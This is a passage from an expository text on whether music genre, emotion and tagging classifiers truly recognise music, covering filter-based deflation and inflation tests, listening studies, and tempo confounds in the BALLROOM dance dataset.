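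Sturm expected people to object that the mixtures were not real music and that real but little-known songs would be a fairer test. He replied with the example of a horse that taps out sums. Asking it to add every pair of digits would show only that it keeps answering, so he preferred to ask it which sums make five. He argued that a reversed question can expose what a system has learned when more of the usual questions cannot. The objection is still partly valid, because classifiers are often overconfident about material unlike their training data. Matityaho and Furst noticed in 1995 that an early genre system labelled silence classical and white noise pop. Confident answers to nonsense show that the confidence means little, but they do not show how a system handles ordinary songs.

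### Deflation and inflation

The early filtering experiment had no fixed procedure. Sturm adjusted filters until the label changed, and another researcher could not say exactly when the test had succeeded or failed. In his 2014 paper on "horses", Sturm proposed a general method for testing whether a system's high score comes from confounds, and compared it to the controlled experiments on Clever Hans. He applied the method to three leading systems in two experiments and concluded that all three had earned excellent scores without using musical knowledge. He also released the materials for repeating the work. In his message to colleagues about the paper, he called the method a sanity test that could also suggest how to improve a system.

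In *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues (2014) set out the procedure step by step for systems that attach descriptive tags to recordings. They used the simplest case, deciding whether a recording contains singing, because people rarely disagree about that, unlike genre.

They distinguish a system's true performance from its figure of merit on a particular test set. True performance is how well the system can be expected to do on all recordings of the relevant kind. Nobody can observe it directly, and the figure of merit serves as an estimate. They call an evaluation valid if the figure of merit is good when, and only when, the true performance is high. For a comparison of two systems to be valid, the one with the better figure must also have the higher true performance.

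Gouyon and colleagues argue that a score is not a valid indicator of a trained system's true performance if an experimenter can drive the score down to chance or up to nearly perfect by altering the test recordings without changing their content. The system does not change after training, so its true performance stays the same while the score moves.

The test depends on the alterations being irrelevant, and the researchers set two conditions for this. First, a person who would describe the original recording as containing singing must describe the altered one the same way. Second, the distribution of features across the altered recordings must not differ noticeably from that of the originals. The second condition is meant to answer the objection that the system was simply never trained on this kind of sound.

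Another bank of filters produced the alterations. It splits a recording into 96 frequency channels which, added back together, reproduce the original almost exactly. The program picks any number of channels at random and turns each one down by at most 20 decibels. This is gentler than the earlier method of switching channels off entirely, but a 20-decibel cut still leaves only a hundredth of a channel's power. Gouyon and colleagues therefore ran listening tests and compared the distributions of the features, and they reported that the filters met both conditions. Other alterations are possible, such as slightly changing the speed or pitch, which would also be irrelevant to whether somebody is singing, though speed may well matter to genre.

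Deflation, the search for a low score, goes as follows.

1. Start with every test recording in its original form.
2. Run the system and find the recordings that it labels correctly.
3. Make a new random filter.
4. Replace each of those recordings with its original passed through the new filter, and leave all the others as they are.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score is no better than guessing.

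Inflation applies the same search to the recordings that the system labels incorrectly, and it stops when the score is close to perfect. Each new filter starts from the original recording, so the sound does not get steadily worse. The score can also move in only one direction. For example, once deflation has turned a right answer into a wrong one, it leaves that recording alone.

"No better than guessing" needs a definition, because a guesser may happen to favour one answer. Imagine a program that says "singing" with probability p, whatever the recording. Let x be the number of recordings with singing that the real system gets right, and y the number without singing that it gets right. If X and Y are the guesser's totals, the researchers find the value of p that makes

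P(X ≥ x) × P(Y ≥ y)

as large as possible. If even this largest value is below 0.01, the system is doing better than a guesser plausibly could. Deflation stops when the value rises above 0.01.

In a made-up test set with ten recordings of each kind, a system gets eight of each right. The most favourable guesser has p = 0.5, and the probability that it does at least as well is about 0.055 × 0.055 = 0.003, so the system counts as better than chance. If deflation turns one right answer of each kind wrong, leaving seven and seven, the probability rises to about 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.03, which ends the search. The system is still right 70% of the time, but on a test that small a guesser could do as well. With a hundred recordings of each kind, a system equally good at both would have to drop to about 56% before the search ended. A report that deflation reduced a system to chance therefore means more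 when the test set is large.

The researchers used a similar search to change which of two systems ranked higher. They left unfiltered the recordings that only the first system got right, and filtered the others until the first was significantly better. Then they repeated the search in favour of the second. The significance test counted only recordings on which exactly one system was right. If there are 20 of these, the better system must be right on at least 16, since a fair coin flipped 20 times would land heads that often less than 1% of the time. If both searches succeed, either system can be ranked above the other without changing the systems themselves.

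When they tried deflation and inflation on systems that detect singing, the scores moved clearly in both directions within a few rounds.

### What a search for the worst filter proves

Searching for a filter that changes a classifier's answer is a severe test, because only one filter per recording has to succeed. If each random filter has a 10% chance of changing the answer for a given song, and the filters act independently, the probability that at least one of 20 filters changes it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The table gives the same calculation for a steadier system and a more fragile one.

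| Chance that one filter changes the answer | After 1 filter | After 5 filters | After 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |

A system could therefore lose 88% of its right answers even if almost any single filter leaves it unharmed. Real filters are not independent of one another, however. Some songs would change label easily and others never would, so the curve would probably flatten out sooner than the table suggests.

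Inflation deserves even more suspicion, because the experimenter uses the correct labels to decide which recordings to filter again. A program that in effect picks one of ten genres at random each time the sound changes would start with 10% correct and reach about 90% after 21 rounds of inflation, despite having no ability to recognize genre. The improvement comes from the experimenter's use of the labels, as if Hans had been allowed to tap again after every mistake and nobody had recorded the failures.

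Gouyon and colleagues would accept much of this. They distinguish their work from a robustness test, which measures how well a system performs on noisy or poor-quality sound, and they don't claim that the filtered test sets resemble what a system will process in use. They compare their search to one by Szegedy and colleagues, who had found imperceptible changes that made image classifiers fail. But Gouyon and colleagues wanted to test whether the score is a valid indicator, and for that it may not matter that the filters are unusual.

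The original test recordings, however, were chosen without reference to the system's answers, so the score on them is still a fair estimate of how often the system will reproduce the labels of similar, unfiltered recordings. The searches instead undermine the inference that a system with a high score recognises genre by what listeners hear as genre.

A system whose answer changes when the sound is filtered may still use musical information. Suppose a system chooses between country and jazz by adding a rhythm score and a spectrum score, and answers "country" if the total is above zero. For one song, the rhythm score is +3 and the spectrum score is +1. If filtering can lower the spectrum score to no less than −2, the total stays at +1 or above and the answer doesn't change. For a second song, the rhythm score is only +1, so the same filtering brings the total to −1 and the answer becomes "jazz".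 The system uses rhythm for both songs. The changed answer shows that the spectrum can outweigh the rhythm in the second song, which is a fault, but a smaller one than ignoring rhythm.

The extent and speed of the decline therefore matter more than the fact that a search succeeded. If deflation reduces accuracy on a large test set to chance, then for most of the recordings any musical evidence the system used was too weak to withstand a change of tone. The first round is especially informative because it applies one random filter to every recording the system got right, before any selection has taken place. The drop in that round measures the effect of an ordinary filter rather than the worst one. Sturm's country song has no such first round, and without a count of the filters that failed to fool AdaBFFs, nobody can tell whether the system was fragile or whether it took a long search to fool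 it.

### Two replies that Sturm expected

The systems measure the spectrum, so changing it naturally affects their output. Sturm agreed that this was no surprise, but he was puzzled that systems so sensitive to spectral balance could do so well on GTZAN. If spectral balance has little to do with genre for a listener, but a system that relies on it gets 80% of the labels right, then spectral balance probably correlates with the labels in that dataset. This suspicion is reasonable but not yet demonstrated. Genres do differ somewhat in their spectra, since distorted guitars and orchestral strings have different spectra, and a system could be detecting the instruments in a crude way that filtering easily disrupts.

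The other reply is that if filtering confuses a system, its builders could add filtered copies of the songs to the training data. Sturm noted that there is no unfiltered original to start from, because microphones and mixing desks have already filtered every recording, and that someone would have to decide which filters to use and how many. He also doubted that the extra copies would help a system learn genre any more completely.

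His doubt seems too sweeping. If the same country song appears in training with many different tonal balances, tonal balance predicts its label poorly, and training will favour any pattern in the features that varies less between the copies. Whether that pattern is musical depends on what the feature extractor has kept. AdaBFFs averages its features over three seconds, so it has little information about the order of events in a song, and adding filtered copies can't restore it. Training on filtered copies might help substantially in a system with richer features.

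Training a system on filtered copies would still protect it only against filtering. A filter does not change the pitch of the notes, so the system could still use pitch in ways that have nothing to do with genre. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, tested a genre classifier for one such cue, the exact reference pitch to which the musicians had tuned. They shifted the pitch of the recordings, examined how the accuracy varied with the shift, and concluded that the classifier potentially depended on tuning. They chose the suspected cue in advance and changed it by known amounts, which is closer to what Pfungst did with his blinders than a random search is. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, write that slight, irrelevant changes to the audio can reveal what a system relies on, as well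 as make it fail.

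## Emotion and tag classifiers

Two listeners who agree that a song is reggae may still disagree about whether it is happy. Researchers also have not settled on the form that an emotion label should take. Some datasets assign each recording a category such as "sad". Others rate it on scales such as valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how excited it is), and the system has to predict the ratings.

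In autotagging, one song may have the tags "rock", "guitar", "female vocal" and "80s", so the system makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each tag. In *Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models*, Won, Ferraro and colleagues (2020) point out that a tag usually applies to a whole song, even if what it describes occurs in only part of the song. A system may therefore train on an excerpt tagged "female vocal" in which nobody sings.

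Emotion recognition uses much the same features and scoring as genre recognition, and some emotion systems are adapted genre systems. In his 2013 paper on emotion recognition, Sturm argued that his criticism of genre experiments also applied to emotion experiments. In his view, predicting ratings instead of categories made no difference, because the experiment still measured only how well a system reproduced the ground truth.

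### The MIREX mood task

MIREX has included a mood classification task since 2007. It used 600 excerpts, each with one mood label, which Hu and colleagues took from the CDs of a professional music distribution service. The organisers had people check the labels, and they tested the differences between systems for statistical significance. They also seem to have taken some care to prevent systems from inferring mood from genre. Sturm acknowledged these precautions, but objected that the organisers had not controlled for production, instrumentation or repeated artists. He concluded that the results could not show which system was good at labelling music by emotion, or which was better than another.

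This conclusion is stronger than his evidence. An uncontrolled property distorts the results only if it varies with the mood labels and the systems can detect it, and Sturm measured neither in the MIREX excerpts. He did show that researchers had drawn conclusions without ruling the problem out. For example, a 2010 review by Kim and colleagues cited the rising MIREX scores as evidence of "rapid progress."

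His criticism of claims about features is more convincing. Song and colleagues tested one emotion system with different sets of features and concluded that spectral features outperformed those based on rhythm and dynamics. Barthet and colleagues wrote that timbre features did best when used alone, and Fu and colleagues that rhythm mattered much more for mood than for genre. Sturm compared this reasoning to a published finding that, across 22 countries, chocolate consumption correlates strongly with the number of Nobel laureates per head. Even if chocolate predicted laureates better than literacy does, that would not show that chocolate has anything to do with winning the prize. In the same way, a feature can be the best predictor of a dataset's mood labels without being relevant to mood.

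### "ABC" and "Lightning Crashes"

To show what a better test might look like, Sturm used CAL500, a collection of 502 songs, each tagged by at least two people. He kept the 116 songs tagged as happy and not sad, and the 49 tagged as sad and not happy. This left out about two-thirds of the collection, including any songs tagged as both, so the task was easier than emotion recognition usually is.

Sturm's classifier was a version of SRCAM, one of the systems from his genre experiments. It calculated one error using only the happy training examples and another using only the sad ones, then picked the emotion with the smaller error. Sturm cut the songs into 619 happy and 285 sad segments of about 30 seconds each. He trained the system on half the songs and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

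SRCAM correctly classified 79% of the happy music and 51% of the sad music. Its normalised accuracy of 0.65 was not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its F-score for "happy" was 0.79, lower than the 0.83 that always answering "happy" would score.

Sturm then trained SRCAM on all the songs except "ABC" by the Jackson 5 (happy) and "Lightning Crashes" by Live (sad). SRCAM labelled all four segments of "ABC" and all eight of "Lightning Crashes" correctly. When he passed each song through a filter that changed its tonal balance, SRCAM got all twelve segments wrong. The table gives the errors for four of them.

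| Segment | Happy error, original | Sad error, original | Happy error, filtered | Sad error, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ABC", first | 0.300 | 0.754 | 0.646 | 0.451 |
| "ABC", fourth | 0.271 | 0.819 | 0.622 | 0.507 |
| "Lightning Crashes", seventh | 0.690 | 0.359 | 0.301 | 1.012 |
| "Lightning Crashes", eighth | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.419 | 1.307 |

The last segment of "Lightning Crashes" was nearly a tie before filtering, so a small change could easily have changed the result. In the other three rows, filtering reversed a clear answer, and the new answer was also clear. In every segment of "Lightning Crashes", the filtered version fitted the happy examples better than the original had fitted the sad ones.

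These are only two songs, and Sturm chose the filters for their effect. He wrote that he could reproduce the behaviour with other excerpts, but did not say how many he tried or how often this failed. He also admitted that the system was not state of the art. A classifier that recognises only half of the sad music may be easier to fool than a better one.

The filter could also more plausibly change a song's mood than its genre. Turning down the treble will not make disco into classical music, but it might make a song sound a little gloomier. Sturm did not ask listeners whether the filtered songs kept their mood. It is hard to believe that a change of tone could make "ABC" sad, so this objection does little to justify the system's answers here, but it would matter more for songs whose mood is less clear.

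Song, Barthet and their colleagues had found spectral and timbre features to be best for emotion. Sturm also argued that if changes that don't matter to a listener affect these features so easily, that counts against using them. He allowed that an illusion of emotion recognition could be useful for some purposes, and cited work on a robot that dances to the beat and emotion of music.

### Detecting singing

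Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues avoided several of these weaknesses in their 2014 study of autotagging. They asked only whether a recording contains singing, checked the labels of their three datasets by listening carefully, and applied an artist filter. Their co-author Thibault Langlois had mostly blamed the datasets in his reply to Sturm.

They tested three kinds of system. SVMBFFs summarises 17 spectral measurements by their means and standard deviations and finds a boundary between recordings with and without singing. VQMM, which Langlois had developed with Marques, matches each slice of sound to one of 75 typical sounds, then learns the order in which these sounds tend to occur with and without singing. The third was SRCAM again. On a broader test with 97 of CAL500's tags, the three systems outperformed four published systems, with average F-scores of 0.40 to 0.42 compared with 0.26 to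 0.30.

The table shows their scores for singing on the original recordings. The first number in each pair is the F-score for recordings with singing, and the second is for those without.

| Dataset | With singing | Without singing | SVMBFFs | VQMM | SRCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL500 | 444 | 58 | 0.95, 0.45 | 0.95, 0.54 | 0.95, 0.57 |
| MagTag5k | 1,626 | 723 | 0.89, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.66 | 0.90, 0.76 |
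| MSD24k | 1,146 | 531 | 0.91, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.66 | 0.91, 0.80 |

The 0.95 for CAL500 is only 0.01 higher than a program would get by always answering "singing". The systems did much better on the other two datasets, where they also recognised most of the recordings without singing.

The researchers then ran deflation and inflation, the searches for filters that make right answers wrong or wrong answers right. For all three kinds of system, they reported that scores after deflation were no longer significantly better than guessing, and that average F-scores after inflation were between 0.89 and 1.0. They also compared every pair of systems on each test set, and could always make either one significantly better than the other within a few rounds. The inflated scores are weak evidence by themselves, because that search relies on the correct labels. The deflated scores are stronger evidence against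 the systems, provided that the filters left the singing as easy to hear.

To check this, Gouyon and colleagues played 32 half-minute clips to volunteers online. Sixteen were originals and the rest were filtered versions of the same recordings. Half of the volunteers heard the originals first and half heard the filtered clips first, in case singing was easier to detect on a second hearing. The 152 people who finished the test correctly judged whether someone was singing about 98% of the time, with no significant difference between original and filtered clips, so the filters did not make singing hard for people to hear. This is much stronger evidence than in Sturm's earlier experiments, which relied on his own judgement of the filtered songs.

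The researchers also wanted to show that the filtered recordings were not a kind of sound the systems had never been trained on. They trained simple classifiers to tell the features of training recordings from those of test recordings, which should be difficult if the two sets are alike. From the results they calculated an upper limit on the difference between the sets. On CAL500, this limit was 0.34 and 0.38 in two trials with unfiltered test recordings, 0.35 after inflation and 0.39 after deflation. On MSD24k, however, it rose from 0.24 and 0.27 to 0.39 after deflation.

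This evidence is weaker than the listening test. Gouyon and colleagues acknowledged that their simple classifiers were poor at detecting differences. The comparison also pools all the recordings, although the search needed to filter only some of them. A few recordings could change greatly in ways that mislead a system without making the whole set look very different.

They concluded that the systems had probably learned some confound that correlated with singing in these datasets, but they did not identify it. The results are also consistent with the systems detecting the voice itself, but only by the rough shape of its spectrum, which would be a poor but relevant cue.

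Gouyon and colleagues limited their conclusion to the three datasets and did not claim that the scores for every other tag were uninformative. But they asked how the same kind of evaluation could be trusted for tags such as "aggressive vocals" or "falsetto" if it could not show whether a system recognised singing.

### Later tests of taggers and emotion models

By 2020, neural networks had replaced most of the older taggers. Won and colleagues compared several of them on three datasets, then altered the test recordings in four ways without retraining the networks. They shifted the pitch up or down by a semitone, sped the recordings up or slowed them down by a factor of about 1.4, compressed the dynamic range, and added white noise. They did not search for the alterations that would hurt performance most, so the results are closer to the effect of an ordinary change in sound.

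Compression did the least harm, and the heavier of two levels of noise did the most. The ranking of the networks depended on the alteration. Musicnn coped well with changes of speed but was relatively vulnerable to changes of pitch, while Harmonic CNN did best overall except in heavy noise. Won and colleagues concluded that the usual scores were not enough to evaluate a tagger. Their results agree with what Gouyon and colleagues found about rankings, but come from more modern systems and a much milder test. Some of the alterations were relevant to the tags, however. At 1.4 times the speed, a song at 100 beats per minute becomes one at 140, and a tag describing its mood might reasonably change.

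Many recent systems use a large pretrained model to turn a recording into an embedding, a long list of numbers that serves as the recording's features. In *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three such models with changes of volume, low-pass filtering, reverberation and reduced audio resolution. They trained a simple classifier to recognise instruments from the embeddings of unaltered recordings and tested it on altered ones. It usually did worse as the effect grew stronger. The researchers tried to find and remove the direction in which each effect moved the embeddings, but this rarely helped because the direction varied from one recording to another.

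Katsis, Lyberatos and colleagues (2025) did a similar test for emotion in *Exploring How Audio Effects Alter Emotion with Foundation Models*. They trained a small classifier on top of each of three pretrained models: MERT, trained on music; CLAP, trained to match sounds with text; and Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. One of their datasets, EMOPIA, has 1,087 clips of pop piano music labelled as excitement, anger, sadness or calmness. The table shows how much the F-score on EMOPIA changed when they turned an audio effect up from its lowest setting to its highest.

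| Effect | Qwen2-Audio | MERT | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Reverberation | −0.16 | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| Chorus | −0.31 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Equalisation | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.03 |

Equalisation, the effect most like Sturm's filters, made little difference here. This is mildly encouraging, but the comparison starts from the lowest setting, not the untouched recording, so it would not show any drop already present at that setting. The filters were also smoother than Sturm's, and nobody had searched for ones that would lower the scores. On a separate dataset of solo instruments, stronger equalisation lowered the F-score by 0.10 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.19 for MERT.

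Distortion lowered scores the most, but some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. As distortion increased, all three systems answered "anger" more often and "calmness" less often, and a heavily distorted piano may well sound angrier to people too. Katsis and colleagues scored the altered clips against the original labels and left new human ratings for future work. Without those ratings, a falling score doesn't show whether distortion misled the system or changed the mood of the music.

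Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) avoided most of this ambiguity by making very small changes to the input. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, they tested networks that predict emotion ratings for excerpts of film music. They adjusted the input step by step to push the predictions as far as possible from the human ratings. One network predicted seven qualities that musicians had rated, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and calculated the emotions from those alone. It was substantially more robust than an ordinary network and about as robust as networks trained on altered inputs.

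This is the most hopeful of the recent results because it suggests that making a system use musical qualities can also make it harder to fool. An ordinary network with the same structure was less robust, so the structure alone does not explain the difference. But the more robust network also learned from the musicians' ratings, which the ordinary networks never received, and it may have done better simply because it had more information to learn from.

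Training for a particular disturbance can also help. *Music Auto-Tagging with Robust Music Representation Learned via Domain Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that mixing music with noise during training improved a tagger's performance on noisy recordings, but that adding noisy examples could also make existing performance worse.

It is therefore hard to say whether taggers and emotion models have become more robust overall since 2014. Recent models still lose accuracy when the sound changes, but the studies use different tasks, datasets and alterations, and none compares an old system with a new one on the same test. Gouyon and colleagues' singing test would be a good first choice for such a comparison, since they released their data and code and had already checked that people could still hear the singing after the alterations.

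## Dance music recognised by tempo

Aggelos Pikrakis won the Latin genre task in the 2013 MIREX campaign with a deep network that reached an accuracy of 77.6%. The recordings for that task are not public, so Sturm, Kereliuk and Pikrakis (2014), in *A closer look at deep learning neural networks*, studied the same design on BALLROOM, a public dataset of 698 half-minute excerpts of ballroom dance music. They stretched the recordings in time and concluded that the system's high score seemed to come from a link between tempo and label.

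In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm analysed the BALLROOM system and ran five experiments on it. He called it DeSPerF, for a deep network trained on spectral periodicity features. He combined the slow and Viennese waltzes into one class, which left seven labels, and used 492 excerpts for training and 206 for testing. DeSPerF labelled 190 of the 206 correctly, or 92%, compared with 14.3% expected from random choice.

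### What the features can carry

DeSPerF's features describe how closely a passage of music matches itself a moment later. The system takes ten seconds of a recording at a time and starts a new segment every second. Every 5 milliseconds within a segment, it describes the broad shape of the spectrum over a tenth of a second with 13 numbers. It then compares the segment with a copy of itself, shifted by some lag. If m(t) is the list of 13 numbers for slice t, and the segment has N slices, the distance at a lag of l slices is

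d(l) = √( Σ ‖m(t + l) − m(t)‖² ) / (N − l),

where the sum covers every slice that has a partner l slices later. The distance dips when the lag equals the time between repetitions in the music. The system calculates it for 800 lags, up to 4 seconds, and rescales the result so that a dip becomes a value near 1. Music without any repetition gives values around 0.5.

One of the waltzes in BALLROOM has a tempo of about 180 beats per minute, so a beat lasts a third of a second and a bar of three beats lasts one second. Its features repeat about every 0.33 seconds, and their highest peaks are about a second apart.

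The network turns each segment's 800 numbers into a probability for each dance, and the recording gets the label given to the most segments. The network seems larger than the task requires. Sturm switched off the half of its 500 first-layer units with the weakest connections to the input, and the scores stayed exactly the same.

The features given to the network omit much of the music. They cover only frequencies from 110 Hz to about 4,400 Hz, which may leave out most of the energy of bass drums and cymbals. Thirteen numbers are also too few to describe any detail of the spectrum narrower than about 11 semitones, almost an octave, so DeSPerF cannot be using melody or harmony. Because d(l) measures how much two moments differ but not at which frequencies, it also discards nearly all the information about instruments.

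The features retain only timing, and only over short spans. Sturm estimated that they can describe a one-bar pattern only if it fits twice into the 4 seconds of lags. In music with four beats to the bar, this requires a tempo above 120 beats per minute, or above 240 for a two-bar pattern. Many of the Cha Cha recordings are built on a two-bar pattern, with a cowbell on every beat and syncopated piano or brass, but they are played at about half that tempo.

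### Four ways to reproduce the labels

BALLROOM comes from a website for ballroom dancers. Dixon, Gouyon and Widmer (2004), in *Towards Characterisation of Music via Rhythmic Patterns*, collected it because listeners largely agree about which dance a piece is for. They wanted to test whether rhythmic patterns indicate particular genres. A typical Cha Cha pattern, for example, is three quarter notes followed by two eighth notes. Sturm heard this pattern in the Cha Cha recordings, though other instruments often obscured it, and also in many of the Tangos.

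A program could also reproduce many of the labels by recognising instruments. Only the Tangos have a bandoneon (a kind of concertina), and only the Sambas have a cuica (a drum with a squeaking sound). DeSPerF's features rule out this explanation, but not tempo. The table compares the tempo limits Sturm gives for competition music with the ranges Dixon and colleagues found in the dataset. I halved their Samba figures because they counted its beats in eighth notes.

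| Dance | Competition limits (beats per minute) | Range in BALLROOM |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz | 84–90 | 78–106 |
| Rumba | 100–108 | 73–145 |
| Samba | 100–104 | 69–124 |
| Cha Cha | 120–128 | 92–137 |
| Tango | 124–132 | 112–135 |
| Jive | 168–176 | 124–182 |
| Viennese Waltz | 174–180 | 168–186 |
| Quickstep | 200–208 | 189–216 |

Some dances, such as Quickstep, have a narrow tempo range almost to themselves, while the ranges of Rumba, Cha Cha and Tango overlap. Gouyon, Dixon and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating rhythmic descriptors for musical genre classification*, measured how well a classifier could do using tempo alone. The next table compares their results with those of Dixon and colleagues, who also used all eight dances.

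| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always the most common dance) | 16% |
| One-bar rhythmic pattern, without its tempo | 50% |
| Tempo estimated by a program | 52% |
| Correct tempo | 82% |
| Rhythmic pattern, correct tempo and other timing features | 96% |

The correct tempo was far more useful than the rhythmic pattern the dataset was created to study. Estimated tempo did much worse because programs often find a beat at half or twice the right speed, as people sometimes do when tapping along.

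Sturm also built a classifier that used only tempo. It reproduced many of the labels but confused dances with similar tempi, which DeSPerF mostly avoided. He then doubled the tempo of every Cha Cha, Rumba and slow Waltz and halved that of every Jive, Quickstep and Samba, after which the classifier did about as well as DeSPerF. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he used the correct labels to decide which tempi to double or halve. The same method would separate even two dances with identical tempi. The result does show how well a system could do if something else in the recording indicated which multiple of the tempo to use.

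Even features with no obvious musical meaning can predict the labels. Sturm reduced each list of 800 numbers to its mean, its variance and the number of times it crosses 0.5. A nearest-neighbour classifier using only these three figures was right more than 70% of the time.

### Small changes of tempo

For his first experiment, Sturm changed either the speed or the pitch of the test recordings while keeping the other constant. As in the filtering tests, he used deflation to lower the score and inflation to raise it, but instead of trying random filters, he increased the alteration in 1% steps until the classifier's answer changed.

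Pitch shifts of up to 16%, or about two and a half semitones, had little effect, as the analysis of the features had predicted. But changing the tempo by no more than 5 or 6% was enough to lower the accuracy to chance or raise it to 100%. A 5% change makes a 30-second excerpt only a second and a half longer or shorter. *A Tempo-Insensitive Representation of Rhythmic Patterns* (Jensen, Christensen and Jensen, 2009) had described a 3% change of tempo as hardly noticeable.

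This search tried only a few sizes of tempo change, which limits how far the searching itself could make the system look worse than it is. DeSPerF correctly classified the 16 recordings it had previously got wrong once their tempi were moved towards the median for their dance. It misclassified the recordings it had got right once their tempi were moved away from that median. Fragility alone would not explain this pattern. An average increase of 3.7 beats per minute was enough to make DeSPerF misclassify one group of 12 Cha Cha excerpts, most of them as Tango.

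In a later experiment, Sturm changed the speed of every test recording, whether or not DeSPerF had labelled it correctly. With changes of up to 8% in either direction, DeSPerF gave half of the recordings three different labels. Across 32 speeds within 15% of the original, it labelled waltzes correctly 66% of the time, but it labelled each of the other dances incorrectly more than half the time.

He expected he could get any label he wanted by choosing the right tempo. He found several narrow tempo ranges in which DeSPerF gave the same label to every recording of two or three dances.

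| Test recordings | New tempo (beats per minute) | Label given to all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Cha Cha, Rumba, Tango | 95–96.5 | Rumba |
| Cha Cha, Jive, Tango | 129–130.5 | Tango |
| Cha Cha, Rumba | 139.7–143.7 | Waltz |
| Cha Cha, Jive | 144.5–147.5 | Samba |
| Cha Cha, Tango | 155.8–157 | Waltz |
| Jive, Quickstep | 229–232 | Cha Cha |

Changing the tempo of the Cha Chas can therefore make DeSPerF label them as Rumbas, Tangos, Waltzes or Sambas, even though their rhythmic patterns stay the same. This is strong evidence that DeSPerF does not recognise a Cha Cha by its pattern. But Sturm found no tempo at which all the test recordings received the same label, so something besides tempo must also affect the label. DeSPerF also does not simply match a list of dance tempi, since 142 beats per minute is not a usual waltz tempo, or half or twice one.

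### Noise bursts and invented rhythms

Sturm tested how DeSPerF responds to tempo alone by making 200 recordings of a short burst of noise repeated at a steady rate, from 50 to 260 bursts per minute. DeSPerF gave different labels to different ranges of rates, with high confidence. For Jive, Quickstep and Tango, these ranges matched the tempos in the training recordings, as well as half and twice those tempos. For Cha Cha and Rumba, they matched only twice the training tempos, and for Samba only half.

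The rate of the bursts was therefore enough to produce a confident answer. This doesn't show that DeSPerF ignores everything else in real music, because the bursts contained no other cues, and even a dance teacher would have had to go by tempo.

Sturm's next experiment added a basic form of metre, the grouping of beats into bars. He stressed every second, third or fourth burst, either by making it four times as strong or by removing the low frequencies from the others. The waltzes in BALLROOM are the only dances with three beats to the bar, so a system that recognised them by their metre should have favoured Waltz when every third burst was stressed. DeSPerF showed no clear tendency to do so, and most of its answers were the same for all three groupings.

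The features should be able to register these stresses, since a recording with every third burst stressed matches itself best at a lag of three bursts. But noise bursts imitate a waltz poorly, because waltzes often have soft orchestral beats, so DeSPerF may have learned something about metre that only shows up in real recordings. The waltzes did keep their label better than other dances when Sturm changed their speed, but that could also be because they make up a quarter of the dataset and cover two separate ranges of tempo.

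The last experiment resembles Sturm's 2012 test with random mixtures of loops. He generated random two-bar patterns for kick drum, snare, tom and hi-hat, with a one-in-four chance of a note at each sixteenth-note position. To favour Jive, he gave the patterns four beats to the bar, put a stressed kick on the first beat, and kept the tempo between 168 and 176 beats per minute, the dance's competition range.

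Sturm made 6,020 patterns, and DeSPerF classified 447 of them with maximum confidence. It labelled 128 of these Jive, 122 Waltz and 79 Tango, and divided the other 118 among the remaining four dances. Sturm found it hard to hear any likeness between the patterns and the dances DeSPerF assigned them to, but he did not ask other listeners this time.

Random drumming can't fairly be expected to produce many good Jives. The 122 patterns that DeSPerF confidently labelled Waltz are more damaging, because every pattern had four beats to the bar and a waltz has three. They also make it harder to argue that DeSPerF classifies by tempo alone. The tempo of a Viennese Waltz is close to the range Sturm used, which may explain some of these labels, but a Tango is much slower, and DeSPerF labelled 79 patterns Tango with equal confidence. Some other aspect of the patterns must have influenced its choice,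 though not one that Sturm could recognise as the rhythm of the dance. He concluded that the system exploits "some cue highly related to the confounding of tempo with label", but did not claim that the cue is tempo itself.

### A waltz recogniser that would lose

Sturm imagined a system that really does recognise the rhythm of a waltz but can do nothing with music that doesn't have three beats to the bar. It labels every waltz correctly and guesses among the other six dances for everything else. Its recall is 1 for Waltz and 1/6 for each of the others, so its normalised accuracy is

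(1 + 6 × 1/6) / 7 = 2/7, or about 28.6%.

This is twice what random choice would give but far below DeSPerF's score. The waltz recogniser scores higher on plain accuracy, because 52 of the 206 test excerpts are waltzes. It would get all of those right and about 26 of the other 154, or 38% overall, compared with 92% for DeSPerF. A researcher who chose between them by score would pick DeSPerF, even though only the waltz recogniser recognises a rhythm.

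The confusion table would give the researcher reason for doubt, because it would show perfect results for Waltz and guesses for every other class. Changing the tempo by 6% would resolve that doubt, since the waltz recogniser would still score 28.6%, while a search over such changes could lower DeSPerF's score to 14.3%.

### Whether tempo is a fair cue

Tempo matters to ballroom dancers, so a system that uses it may be using relevant information. Dixon and colleagues called it one of the most important features for determining the genre of a dance. In *Dance Music Classification*, Gouyon and Dixon deliberately built a system around tempo, so it would be odd to call it a confound there. Their program estimated the tempo of an excerpt and used it to choose a classifier specialised for that tempo range, which gave an accuracy of about 70% on the eight dances.

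Sturm expected this objection and gave four answers, some better than others. One is that the competition limits determine which music is acceptable at a contest, not what style it belongs to. Several BALLROOM recordings fall outside the limits. The Cha Chas, for example, range from 92 to 137 beats per minute, although the limits are 120 and 128. This answer is correct, but it removes only one of the reasons for thinking tempo relevant, because the recordings still differ in tempo from dance to dance.

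He also pointed out that researchers treat rhythm and tempo as different things. For example, Dixon and colleagues' rhythmic patterns contain no information about tempo. But they added tempo back to reach 96% accuracy. Their work supports the claim that tempo is not rhythm, but it doesn't show that tempo is irrelevant to dance.

His complaint that the objection changes the goal after the fact is only partly fair. Dixon and colleagues did present BALLROOM as a test of rhythmic patterns, but the dataset has never had just one purpose. In the same year, Gouyon and colleagues used the same excerpts to study how relevant tempo was, and concluded that it was very relevant.

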